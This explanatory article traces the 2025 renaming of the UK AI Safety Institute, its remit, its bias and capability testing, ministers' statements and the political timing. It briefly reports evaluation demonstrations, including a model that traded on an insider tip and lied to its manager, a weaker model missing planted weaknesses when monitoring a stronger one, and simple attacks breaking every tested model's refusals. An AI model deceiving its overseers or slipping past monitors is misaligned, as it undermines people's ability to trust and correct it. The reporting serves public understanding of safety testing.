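# The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in 2025

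## The institute before the change, 2023 to 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research body. It tests the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, for abilities that could cause serious harm, and studies ways to make them safer. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. With the renaming, ministers announced a team to work on criminal misuse of AI and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They said that its work would not change, but also that it had a renewed focus. Whether these statements are consistent depends on what the institute did before the renaming, especially how much it worked on bias.

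### A testing body without legal powers

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that DSIT had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. In November 2023 the taskforce's research team became the core of the new institute, while the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT's policy side. The institute remained part of DSIT until the government broke up the department in July 2026. Responsibility for the institute then passed to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. By November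 2026 the institute described itself as part of that office.

No Act of Parliament gives the institute powers over AI companies, and it cannot demand access to a model or delay a release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper ministers presented to Parliament when they founded the institute, states that it is not a regulator, that it is not responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations do not designate any system as safe.

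The institute depends on companies' consent, especially to test models before their public release. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that nine leading companies had agreed to such tests at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later, in *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. They also reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they saw as a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In October 2026, access before release still rested on voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

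### What the words meant

In the institute's founding paper of 2023, ministers defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself is a safety problem in this sense, and so is a terrorist's use of a model to develop a chemical weapon. AI security meant only protecting AI systems themselves from attackers, such as a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs). Under these definitions, nearly everything the institute did about weapons and cyber-attacks was safety work. The "security" in the institute's present name has a broader meaning than in the 2023 paper, closer to national security.

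Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. In one early trial, the institute asked a language model to invent a persona for a simulated social network, as someone spreading disinformation might. The persona was highly convincing, and the institute could have produced thousands like it with little effort. Loss of control is harm caused by a system acting in ways its operators do not intend and cannot stop, for example if it copied itself to other computers and worked around attempts to shut it down.

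Bias means systematic differences in how an AI system treats groups of people, which can amount to unlawful discrimination. For example, a chatbot is biased if it steers girls towards worse-paid careers than boys with the same interests. In the founding paper, bias was one of several topics under societal impacts, a broader heading for the effects of widely used AI on people and institutions. Those effects would include users growing attached to a companion chatbot and so becoming easy to manipulate. AISI could study societal impacts without studying bias, so evidence of work under the broader heading does not by itself show that it studied bias.

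### The promise to examine all the risks

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, shortly before the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" through to the most extreme. The government's press release for the launch a few days later, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used almost the same words, again with bias as the first example, and gave humanity's complete loss of control over AI as the extreme case.

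The founding paper turned the promise into a programme. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it was to do three things: evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the evaluations, ministers listed four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that a malicious person could turn to harm, such as help with cyber-crime, chemistry and biology, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns or the acquisition of weapons;
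- societal impacts, which took in psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and reasoning, trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination;
- the safety and security of the systems, including how well their safeguards (the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help) hold up against attack;
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or to replicate without human help.

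Ministers mentioned bias again among the possible research projects, suggesting techniques for finding it in training data. Their glossary listed evaluating bias as an example of a measure to improve safety. Bias was almost certainly part of the original remit. So was computer crime, although the list did not include fraud or child sexual abuse.

The remit was still loose. Ministers wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover these four areas and that the institute would adjust its activities as the field developed. They wanted it to concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. They noted that many others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, were already working on societal impacts, and they expected some of that testing to wait until after a model's release, when usage data and incident reports would be available. They argued that only governments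 could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A careful reader in 2023 could have guessed that national security would get more of the institute's effort than societal impacts. Because the remit was set out in a policy paper rather than a statute, a later government could narrow it by announcement.

### The work on bias

The institute published tests for bias once, in February 2024, when it included two in a description of its approach to evaluations (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

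The first repeated a 2023 academic study by Bianchi and colleagues, which had found that models that make images from written prompts reproduce and exaggerate stereotypes. Institute staff gave the same prompts to a wider variety of newer models, both open and closed, and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures but still produced the stereotypes. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

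The institute designed the second test itself. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which served as a proxy for class. The language model played the user's friend, as some companion apps do, and recommended a main career based on what it had learned during the friendship. Staff chose careers because they wanted to test for bias that has a real and measurable cost, in this case in earnings. They thought many earlier bias benchmarks lacked this. One profile described a teenager who liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in only 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% for diplomacy and 74% for historian.

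The gap is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. The institute gave figures for only one pair of profiles, did not name the model, and reported a difference between boys and girls without quantifying it. It had also shown the work to delegates at Bletchley, and it cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to convey the state of the field to a broad audience and were not robust evaluations. Staff prepared the in-house material in the lead-up to the summit, so at least some of the bias work seems to date from the taskforce, before the institute formally existed.

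No other bias test appears in the institute's 2024 progress reports, its first evaluation results or the review of its first year. Before the renaming, the institute published only two small studies on bias, both in the same document. It did not disclose how many people worked on them or how much they cost.

The institute planned to follow the bias studies with tests closer to the way people really use chatbots, focusing particularly on psychological and epistemic effects, that is, on users' states of mind and what they come to believe. The list of testing priorities in the same document, which Hogarth had published in nearly the same words four days earlier, has an entry for societal impacts but doesn't mention bias. The entry covers how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for. Bias was therefore no longer among the institute's stated priorities a full year before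 ministers said it would not be a focus.

### The larger programme

Work on the other risks was on a different scale. In May 2024 the institute published its first full set of results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covered five language models already in public use. Later models have long since surpassed these scores, and the results are now of interest because they show what the institute chose to measure.

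Staff tested the models' cyber-attack skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They used 83 public exercises written for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private ones that could not have been in any model's training data. The best models solved more than half of the high-school exercises but made little progress on the university ones. In chemistry and biology, the institute asked the models more than 600 privately written questions and compared their answers with those of human experts, who had web search and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts.

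To test autonomy, staff let models run as agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on a computer without supervision. Two of the models completed 20 to 40% of the tasks that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour, and none of those that could take more than four hours. The most worrying result came from the tests of safeguards, in which all the models complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts after fairly simple attacks on their refusals.

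The exercise did not cover societal impacts, including bias. The institute wrote only that it was researching how AI systems directly affect their users.

The earlier work of the taskforce and the institute shows the same imbalance. For the summit, the security firm Trail of Bits had helped to assess how far a language model could assist a novice with each stage of a cyber-attack, and the company Faculty AI had helped to break models' safeguards, in some cases immediately. Institute staff had tracked models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions, which rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On loss of control, Apollo Research, an evaluation group, supplied a simulated trading firm in which a model acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, showed that a weaker model missed about half of the weaknesses planted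 in a stronger model's code when checking it. These were also demonstrations, with the same limits as the bias studies. But the institute went on to build large test suites for cyber, chemical and biological risks, for agents and for safeguards, and published results from them, while it published nothing further on bias.

Security in the everyday sense was already prominent at the institute. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. In May 2024, Hogarth spoke of building evaluations "with an emphasis on national security-related risks", as quoted in The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) likewise described the May tests as focused on the use of models to undermine national security. All of this was under Sunak's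 Conservative government, nine months before the name changed.

### Societal impacts without bias

The institute had a team for societal impacts. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined in February 2024 to lead it, supported by researchers, engineers and behavioural and social scientists. In the same report, Hogarth announced that Rumman Chowdhury, whom he had named as a research director in October 2023, would not take up that role, in part so that she could continue with other projects. Tess Buckley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, called this a notable loss in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Hogarth did not say what Chowdhury would have worked on, so it is hard to conclude more than that. The institute had 23 technical researchers at that point and more than 30 by May. It gave no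 breakdown by subject, so the size of the societal impacts team is unknown, as is the share of its time, if any, spent on bias.

The institute's main publication of 2024 was *Should AI systems behave like people?*, a survey report released in September. In March, the institute and the polling company Deltapoll had asked 1,583 UK adults how humanlike a chatbot should be. About 61% thought it wrong for a chatbot to express joy or loneliness, and 68% wanted customer service systems to make clear whether the agent was human. Respondents strongly opposed personal relationships with AI. Staff compared answers by gender, age and college education but did not examine whether any AI system treats those groups differently, so the survey is research on societal impacts but not on bias.

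The grants and contracts that the institute described in 2024 and early 2025 support the same conclusion. Ilott and Leung mentioned money for research into systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society, but named no sum and no project on bias. They also invited outside researchers to collaborate on safeguards, the science of evaluation and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. A week after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's list of research posts included an institute-funded study by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could automate AI research.

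The institute could have had a larger bias programme that it did not make public. It kept its methods confidential and published only a selection of results, and Ilott and Leung, who counted 16 models tested in the first year, included "the impacts on society" among the subjects of their test suites. But the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from autumn 2024, again left bias out when it explained what those tests were for. It described societal impacts mainly as psychological risks, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. Staff said they had chosen their areas by looking for the gravest potential harm, for subjects where government has special expertise, and for work that nobody else was duplicating. They added that the societal impacts team had recently widened its scope to include whether AI could enable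 "criminal misuse and social destabilisation". This was about four months before ministers announced a criminal misuse team.

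## What the government announced in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. His department published a press release the same day, titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later he informed Parliament in a written statement titled AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that scrutinised his department.

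Whole sentences recur across the four texts, and all of them include the same main points: a new name, a team on criminal misuse, work with national security bodies, and no focus on bias. But Kyle and his officials described the change differently to journalists, to the audience in Munich and to MPs.

Journalists had the press release before Kyle spoke. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) appeared in The Independent at 00:01 on the Friday, and *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) appeared in Fortune at the same time. The first coverage therefore missed several things that are only in Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

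| | Press release, 14 Feb | Speech, 14 Feb | Written statement, 24 Feb | Letter, 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and free speech | "will not focus on" either | staff "are not looking into" free speech or "deciding what counts as bias" | work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias | "will not focus on issues such as" these |
| Old work or new | work "won't change"; "renewed focus" | matches what people would expect of the institute | priorities that staff "have always focussed on" | matches public expectations |
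| Loss of control | nothing | "catastrophic" | risks "from the models themselves" | same warning as the statement |
| Models from any country, open or closed | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Test results | nothing | for allies, not for the public | for allies | nothing |
| Market access | nothing | testing is "not a barrier" | nothing | nothing |
| Partner bodies | Home Office, Dstl, NCSC, LASR | Home Office, Dstl, NCSC | Home Office, Dstl, NCSC, LASR | Home Office, Dstl, NCSC, LASR |

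### A new team and its partners

The criminal misuse team was the most definite addition. It would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, on crime and security threats to British citizens. Its work would include studying how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told the conference that reports of such AI-generated material from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. Earlier in February, the government had set out plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing these images. The other crime officials named was fraud. In Munich, Kyle gave the example of attackers who used live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million.

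The four texts do not give the team's size, budget or leader, or make clear whether it existed yet. On 24 February Kyle told MPs in the written statement that the institute "will also launch" the team, and told Onwurah in the letter that he had already launched it. The subject was not wholly new, as the institute's staff had reported in autumn 2024 that they were widening their scope to criminal misuse. But ministers had not listed fraud or child sexual abuse in the founding paper of 2023, and a named team with the Home Office as its partner went further than anything the institute had described before.

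The government named three other partners:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, which would help to assess what frontier models can do in dual-use science;
- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security, whose expertise the institute would draw on to study how attackers might use AI;
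- the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a research partnership that ministers had launched in November 2024 to study what AI means for national security.

Kyle did not mention LASR in Munich, and none of the texts explains what it and the institute would do together.

It is hard to tell how much of this was new. The press release describes the partnership with Dstl as a plan. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that the institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government, and that its scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl. Either the work with Dstl began within ten days of the press release, or officials had announced an existing arrangement as if it were new. The word "continue" suggests the latter, as does the fact that the director of GCHQ already sat on the institute's advisory board. The institute also stayed in DSIT, and Kyle did not hand any part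 of it to the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence.

### Testing models from any country

In Munich, Kyle said he had told the institute to be at the forefront of testing models, "wherever they come from, open or closed". The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. Kyle credited American companies with taking security risks seriously, but argued that the UK needed to scrutinise every model regardless of where it was made. He repeated the instruction in both texts for Parliament, but it was not in the press release.

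In this passage he named no company and no country except the United States. Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese firm whose open model had surprised the industry that January, as proof of how suddenly innovation can come. He may well have had Chinese models in mind, though he did not say so.

The instruction gave the institute no new means of carrying it out. The institute can download open models without permission and test closed models through the developer's public service once they are on sale, but it still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. In the four texts, Kyle never mentioned the government's earlier plan to put the institute on a statutory footing.

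He told the conference that the testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation", but urgent scientific work to understand serious risks. This was consistent with the founding paper, but he was also telling companies that sharing a model with the institute would not give the British government a veto.

### Results for allies

After his instruction on testing, Kyle said, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies." He did not say who the allies were, and it is unclear which results he meant. The sentence comes directly after the one on models of any origin, so he may have meant only those tests, but he could also have meant everything the institute finds.

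He put it more softly to MPs. In his written statement, he promised that the institute's "ground-breaking scientific research" would be shared with allies as a sign of the UK's commitment to shared security, but did not mention keeping it from the public. He did not raise the matter with Onwurah, although her committee would have to judge the institute's work partly by what it published. He did promise her that he would update both Houses of Parliament on that work.

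The institute had always withheld some of its results, but ministers had also given it the job of informing the public. In Munich, Kyle mentioned allies but not the public.

He still made some results public in the same speech. He said that AI models had first reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, that abilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over 18 months, and that attackers could get past the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. He named no model or developer. On that evidence, the public would still hear about overall trends, while details about a particular system might reach only governments.

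### Bias and freedom of speech

The wording of the exclusion varied between texts in ways that affect its meaning. In the press release, officials wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. That reads as a decision about the future, so a reader could infer that the institute had focused on those subjects until then, and McKeon's headline presented it that way.

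In Munich, Kyle said the institute's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They were scientists, not politicians, "nor should they be". His use of the present tense implied that there was no such work to stop. His statement to MPs on 24 February, that the work "doesn't centre on" these subjects, was weaker still because it left room for some work on them. In the letter of the same date he returned to the firmer "will not focus", and applied it to "issues such as" bias or freedom of speech, so the exclusion could also cover related subjects.

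Studying bias is also different from deciding what counts as bias. When the institute's staff tested a chatbot's career advice, they measured differences without having to rule on whether those differences were unlawful, or even unfair. Nothing the institute had published suggests that it ever saw such rulings as its job. In Munich, Kyle therefore ruled out a role the institute hadn't had, and he did not address the one it was given in 2023, which was to check models for biased outputs.

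It is even less clear what Kyle meant by freedom of speech, which was not among the areas in the founding paper. The closest subjects there were manipulation and large disinformation campaigns, and he did not say whether the institute would stop working on them. For example, the simulated social network persona from the institute's early trials could count as security research, because a hostile state might run thousands of such personas, or as research on speech, and the texts do not make clear which.

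They also do not mention the institute's societal impacts team. Meyer concluded from the press release that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". That went too far, since officials had excluded bias and free speech but not all societal impacts. His inference was understandable, though. When Kyle and his officials listed what the institute studied, they named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and, only in the speech, AI's potential to undermine human control. They did not mention emotional dependence on chatbots or the spread of false beliefs.

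Meyer also asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply when his article appeared. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance.

### Old priorities or a new focus

In the press release, Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change, but this renewed focus" would protect citizens and allies. His claim that nothing would change appears only there, and it conflicts with both the "renewed focus" in the same sentence and the rest of the release. Officials described a "revitalised" institute and a "reset", and announced that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of the UK's approach to AI from that day. McKeon immediately noticed the contradiction and contrasted the promise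 of no change with the exclusion of bias from the institute's work.

By 24 February, Kyle had mostly stopped presenting the changes as new. His written statement said that security and protection from crime "will continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit", along with priorities its members had always had. He did not repeat that the work wouldn't change, but he had moved closer to that position. His reason is unknown, but one possibility is that telling Parliament he was correcting a misleading name would avoid questions about who had approved a change of remit and what would be lost.

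Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its foundation, took the same position in the press release. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said, and he described the criminal misuse team and a deeper partnership with the national security community as the next stage. Meyer, however, pointed out that the institute had earlier explicitly addressed AI's potential to manipulate public opinion, and the danger that AI could reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services use it. Sunak had given it such tasks, and it had invited grant applications on these topics. Meyer asked Hogarth why the focus on societal risks had gone, but published no answer.

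Hogarth is more convincing about where the effort went, since the institute had published far more on weapons and cyber-attacks than on bias. But the institute's remit had included societal impacts from the first day, so Meyer is more convincing on that point. Hogarth's sentence is also true only if "security" means national security, rather than the narrower meaning it had in the founding paper.

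Kyle's stronger claim, that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities, is wrong about crime. Two paragraphs later, he listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the team was focused on, and both were recent additions.

"Won't change" and "renewed focus" can both be true if Kyle meant that existing projects would continue and new ones would be added. The public record up to that date fits this reading, because the institute had published no test for bias for a year and so had no visible bias work to end. The exclusion would then have stopped no work in February 2025, but staff and grant applicants would have learned from it which subjects were no longer worth proposing.

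### Loss of control

The press release does not mention loss of control. Officials gave weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes as examples of risks, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. Meyer inferred that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", and McKeon likewise listed the risk of AI becoming autonomous as part of its previous remit.

Although Kyle opened his speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", he also warned about losing control of AI. He told the conference that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and spoke of AI agents that were beginning to act of their own accord. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves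 as well as from malicious users. Kyle said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

Kyle repeated the warning to Parliament in milder language. In both the written statement and the letter, he referred to Bengio's report and wrote that the full extent of these risks was unknown and that the country must not ignore them. Neither text contains the words "catastrophic" or "artificial general intelligence". In the statement he added that the institute "will be critical to this mission". But in both texts he gave the same examples of the institute's focus as the press release and did not include loss of control.

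Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, as a risk of "tomorrow", behind misuse by criminals and hostile states. Most people learned of the announcement through news reports of the press release, which was misleading on this point. Reporters can't be blamed for this, because their reports appeared hours before the speech, but the department could have mentioned loss of control in the press release.

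### The agreement with Anthropic

In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. Kyle did not mention it in Munich or in what he sent to Parliament ten days later. According to McKeon, the agreement was the first deal of the government's new Sovereign AI unit.

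The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long and mainly covers how AI tools could help people find government information and use public services online. The two sides also planned to explore the use of AI in science, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to show how people use AI at work. The memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not affect later procurement decisions. The government said it would seek similar agreements with other leading companies, and it published one with OpenAI on 21 July 2025.

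Under one clause of the agreement, DSIT and Anthropic would continue their research collaboration, through the company's existing partnership with the institute, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they carry. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the institute had run pre-deployment tests on Claude only a few months before the agreement. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities and develop robust safeguards.

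DSIT now examined Anthropic's models for dangers through the institute, and hoped to bring those models into public services through the Sovereign AI unit. The department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, at first for people looking for work. Anthropic said that the safeguards and evaluation frameworks it developed with the institute informed how the public sector uses Claude. The institute was thus helping to improve the product of a company that supplied its own department.

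Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was concerned about the use of frontier AI in defence, which she expected to follow from the partnership with Dstl. She wrote that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", or systems might be declared safe before they were ready. Neither the memorandum nor any of Kyle's texts describes such insulation.

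This does not mean that the institute went easy on Anthropic. The institute had no power to license models, so a favourable result could not gain the company market access, and the government had its own reasons to want honest tests because it planned to offer Claude to jobseekers. Pressure more likely came from the institute's need for consent, since relying on a company's goodwill for early access gives a tester a motive not to offend it. The department also wanted Anthropic's help, which gave it a further motive.

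The agreement did not secure that access either. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release but let similar American organisations test it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing of a model. Later that month Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the company had declined a second time. In October a minister said that the UK had been given access to the latest models after all, again by voluntary agreement.

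## Why the change came when it did

Kyle never explained why the institute needed a new name in February 2025 in particular. He had been responsible for the institute since July 2024, and its staff had been testing models for weapons and cyber risks for more than a year. Most commentators linked the timing to the new US president, who had taken office in January. In the week of the renaming, the government denied that it was following the United States, but it was answering questions about its refusal to sign a declaration at a summit in Paris.

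### From the Action Plan to Munich

Starmer's government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a programme to use AI across government and public services and to speed up planning decisions on AI infrastructure in special growth zones. According to PoliticsHome, ministers wanted to "turbocharge growth and boost living standards", and Starmer said in a speech that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers".

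On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones and cost far less to use. Donald Trump took office the same day. One of his first acts was to rescind Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which, as Meyer noted, had set guardrails for the technology, including in areas affecting civil liberties. The future of the American AI Safety Institute, also founded under Biden, was in doubt. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name four weeks after Trump took office. A few days before the inauguration, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) had suggested that the British institute's main attraction might be its stability, as a place to work on safety away from Trump's Washington.

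The AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he dismissed as the theme of an earlier conference, meaning Bletchley, where Sunak had presented the institute. DW quoted him as warning that taking cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

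At the end of the summit, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the US did not. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). The government pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security.

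Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, repeated this account almost word for word in a letter to another peer. The government never said which passages of the statement it objected to or what it wanted added. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

The Americans gave no official reasons. Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the text was too weak and the US because it disliked attempts to regulate AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, offers some support for this. It called a leaked draft vague and short of firm commitments, with only a cursory mention of the aims agreed at Bletchley. It also cited a report in The Times that the US had insisted on leaving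 out existential risk, environmental impacts and the United Nations. If that report was right, American pressure helped produce the kind of text that Britain then called inadequate.

Downing Street denied that it had followed the American lead. BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying "This isn't about the US" and that it was about Britain's own national interest. The prime minister's spokesperson also told journalists that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's comments the day before, after the American objections had become public. He called the US an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

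### When ministers chose the name

Axios reported the new name on 13 February, two days after Vance's speech and one day before Kyle announced it. No earlier report is known, and Kyle has not said when he made the decision.

By 13 February officials had agreed a joint team with the Home Office, settled what the announcement would say about several defence and intelligence bodies, and negotiated a memorandum with Anthropic that was ready to sign. They are unlikely to have done all this in the two days after Vance's speech, so most of the package probably predates it. The name could still have been chosen after the speech, because a minister can add a new name to a press release in an afternoon.

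Proof that Kyle had chosen the name before the Paris summit would rule out Vance's speech there as the cause, but not the wider influence of American politics. Trump had won the election in November 2024, so the British government had had three months to consider how to deal with him. American politicians had also begun to avoid the word "safety" before he took office. Axios noted that a bipartisan bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, which a committee had approved in 2024, would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". British officials who followed Congress could have seen that "safety" was losing support there.

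### A more accurate name

Kyle said he was changing the name because the old one gave the wrong idea of the institute's work. He told ITN before his Munich speech that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said he had spent six or seven months working with the institute and had seen what it did on chemical, biological and radiological risks. He later told Parliament, and Hogarth told the press, that security had always been the institute's focus.

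This explanation comes from named officials and official documents, and has the best independent support. A month before the renaming, TIME described teams of AI researchers and national security officials testing whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber-attacks, or escape their creators' control. The institute's 2024 publications had much the same emphasis.

Even if the old name was misleading, that does not explain the timing. It would have been misleading since at least early 2024, and Kyle had kept it for seven months. He also told ITN that he was being honest about the institute's work on chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks "for the first time", but the institute had already published its results in those areas in May 2024 under the old name.

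Kyle's other statements fit the explanation less well. In Munich he said that the change brought the institute "into line" with most people's idea of its job, and ten days later he wrote to Onwurah that it matched "public expectations" (Kyle, 2025). He cited no survey to support this. If the staff were already doing what people expected, only the name needed to change, but Kyle spoke as though the institute's activities had needed to change too.

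The institute also edited its website. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, a newsletter published on the day of the announcement, quoted Politico's list of the edits. The institute had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". These edits were unnecessary if the only problem was a misleading name. They could still have been a belated correction, because the institute had published nothing on bias for a year.

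The old name also covered some things that the new one does not. A news agency report carried by LBC noted that the remit already included crime and security, but also wider societal impacts and the risk of AI becoming autonomous. "Safety" described the institute's published work as a whole better than "security" did, though "security" fit most of it well.

### Reassuring Washington

Many commentators thought the government had changed the name to please the Trump administration, though no official document gives this reason and no minister has confirmed it. On 13 February, Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the renaming as part of a British effort "to better align with the US". Meyer wrote that it appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Transformer described it as primarily an attempt to "suck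 up to Trump". In November, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, took a similar view.

The number of people who drew this conclusion adds little to the case, since they all reasoned from the same events. Trump had returned to office, Vance had mocked AI safety, and Britain and the US had both declined to sign the Paris declaration. Three days later, the UK government dropped "Safety" from the institute's name.

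Some more direct evidence comes from a statement by Kyle that Axios and Bloomberg both quoted before the announcement. He called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress", which is close to Vance's message in Paris. The line does not appear in his department's press release or in his Munich speech. Officials may have wanted American reporters in particular to have it, or they may have cut it from a draft.

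The new policy of testing models from any country and sharing results with allies would also have appealed to Washington. Kyle told ITN that the institute was "now starting to test models from around the world". He said this three days after Vance warned about technology from authoritarian states, so the policy looked like a British contribution to the same cause. But DeepSeek explains the policy equally well, because any government would have wanted to examine its model that month.

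Ministers had practical reasons to stay on good terms with the US. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary published by Queen Mary University of London, lists the refusal in Paris and the delay to a planned AI bill among several moves that the media had explained as efforts to avoid American tariffs. The institute also depended on American companies. TIME reported that the British government asked the leading laboratories for their models' weights in 2023 and they flatly refused. Officials dropped the request and came to believe that keeping the companies friendly was more important. By January 2025, TIME added, Labour also wanted to avoid antagonising them because it hoped they would expand in Britain.

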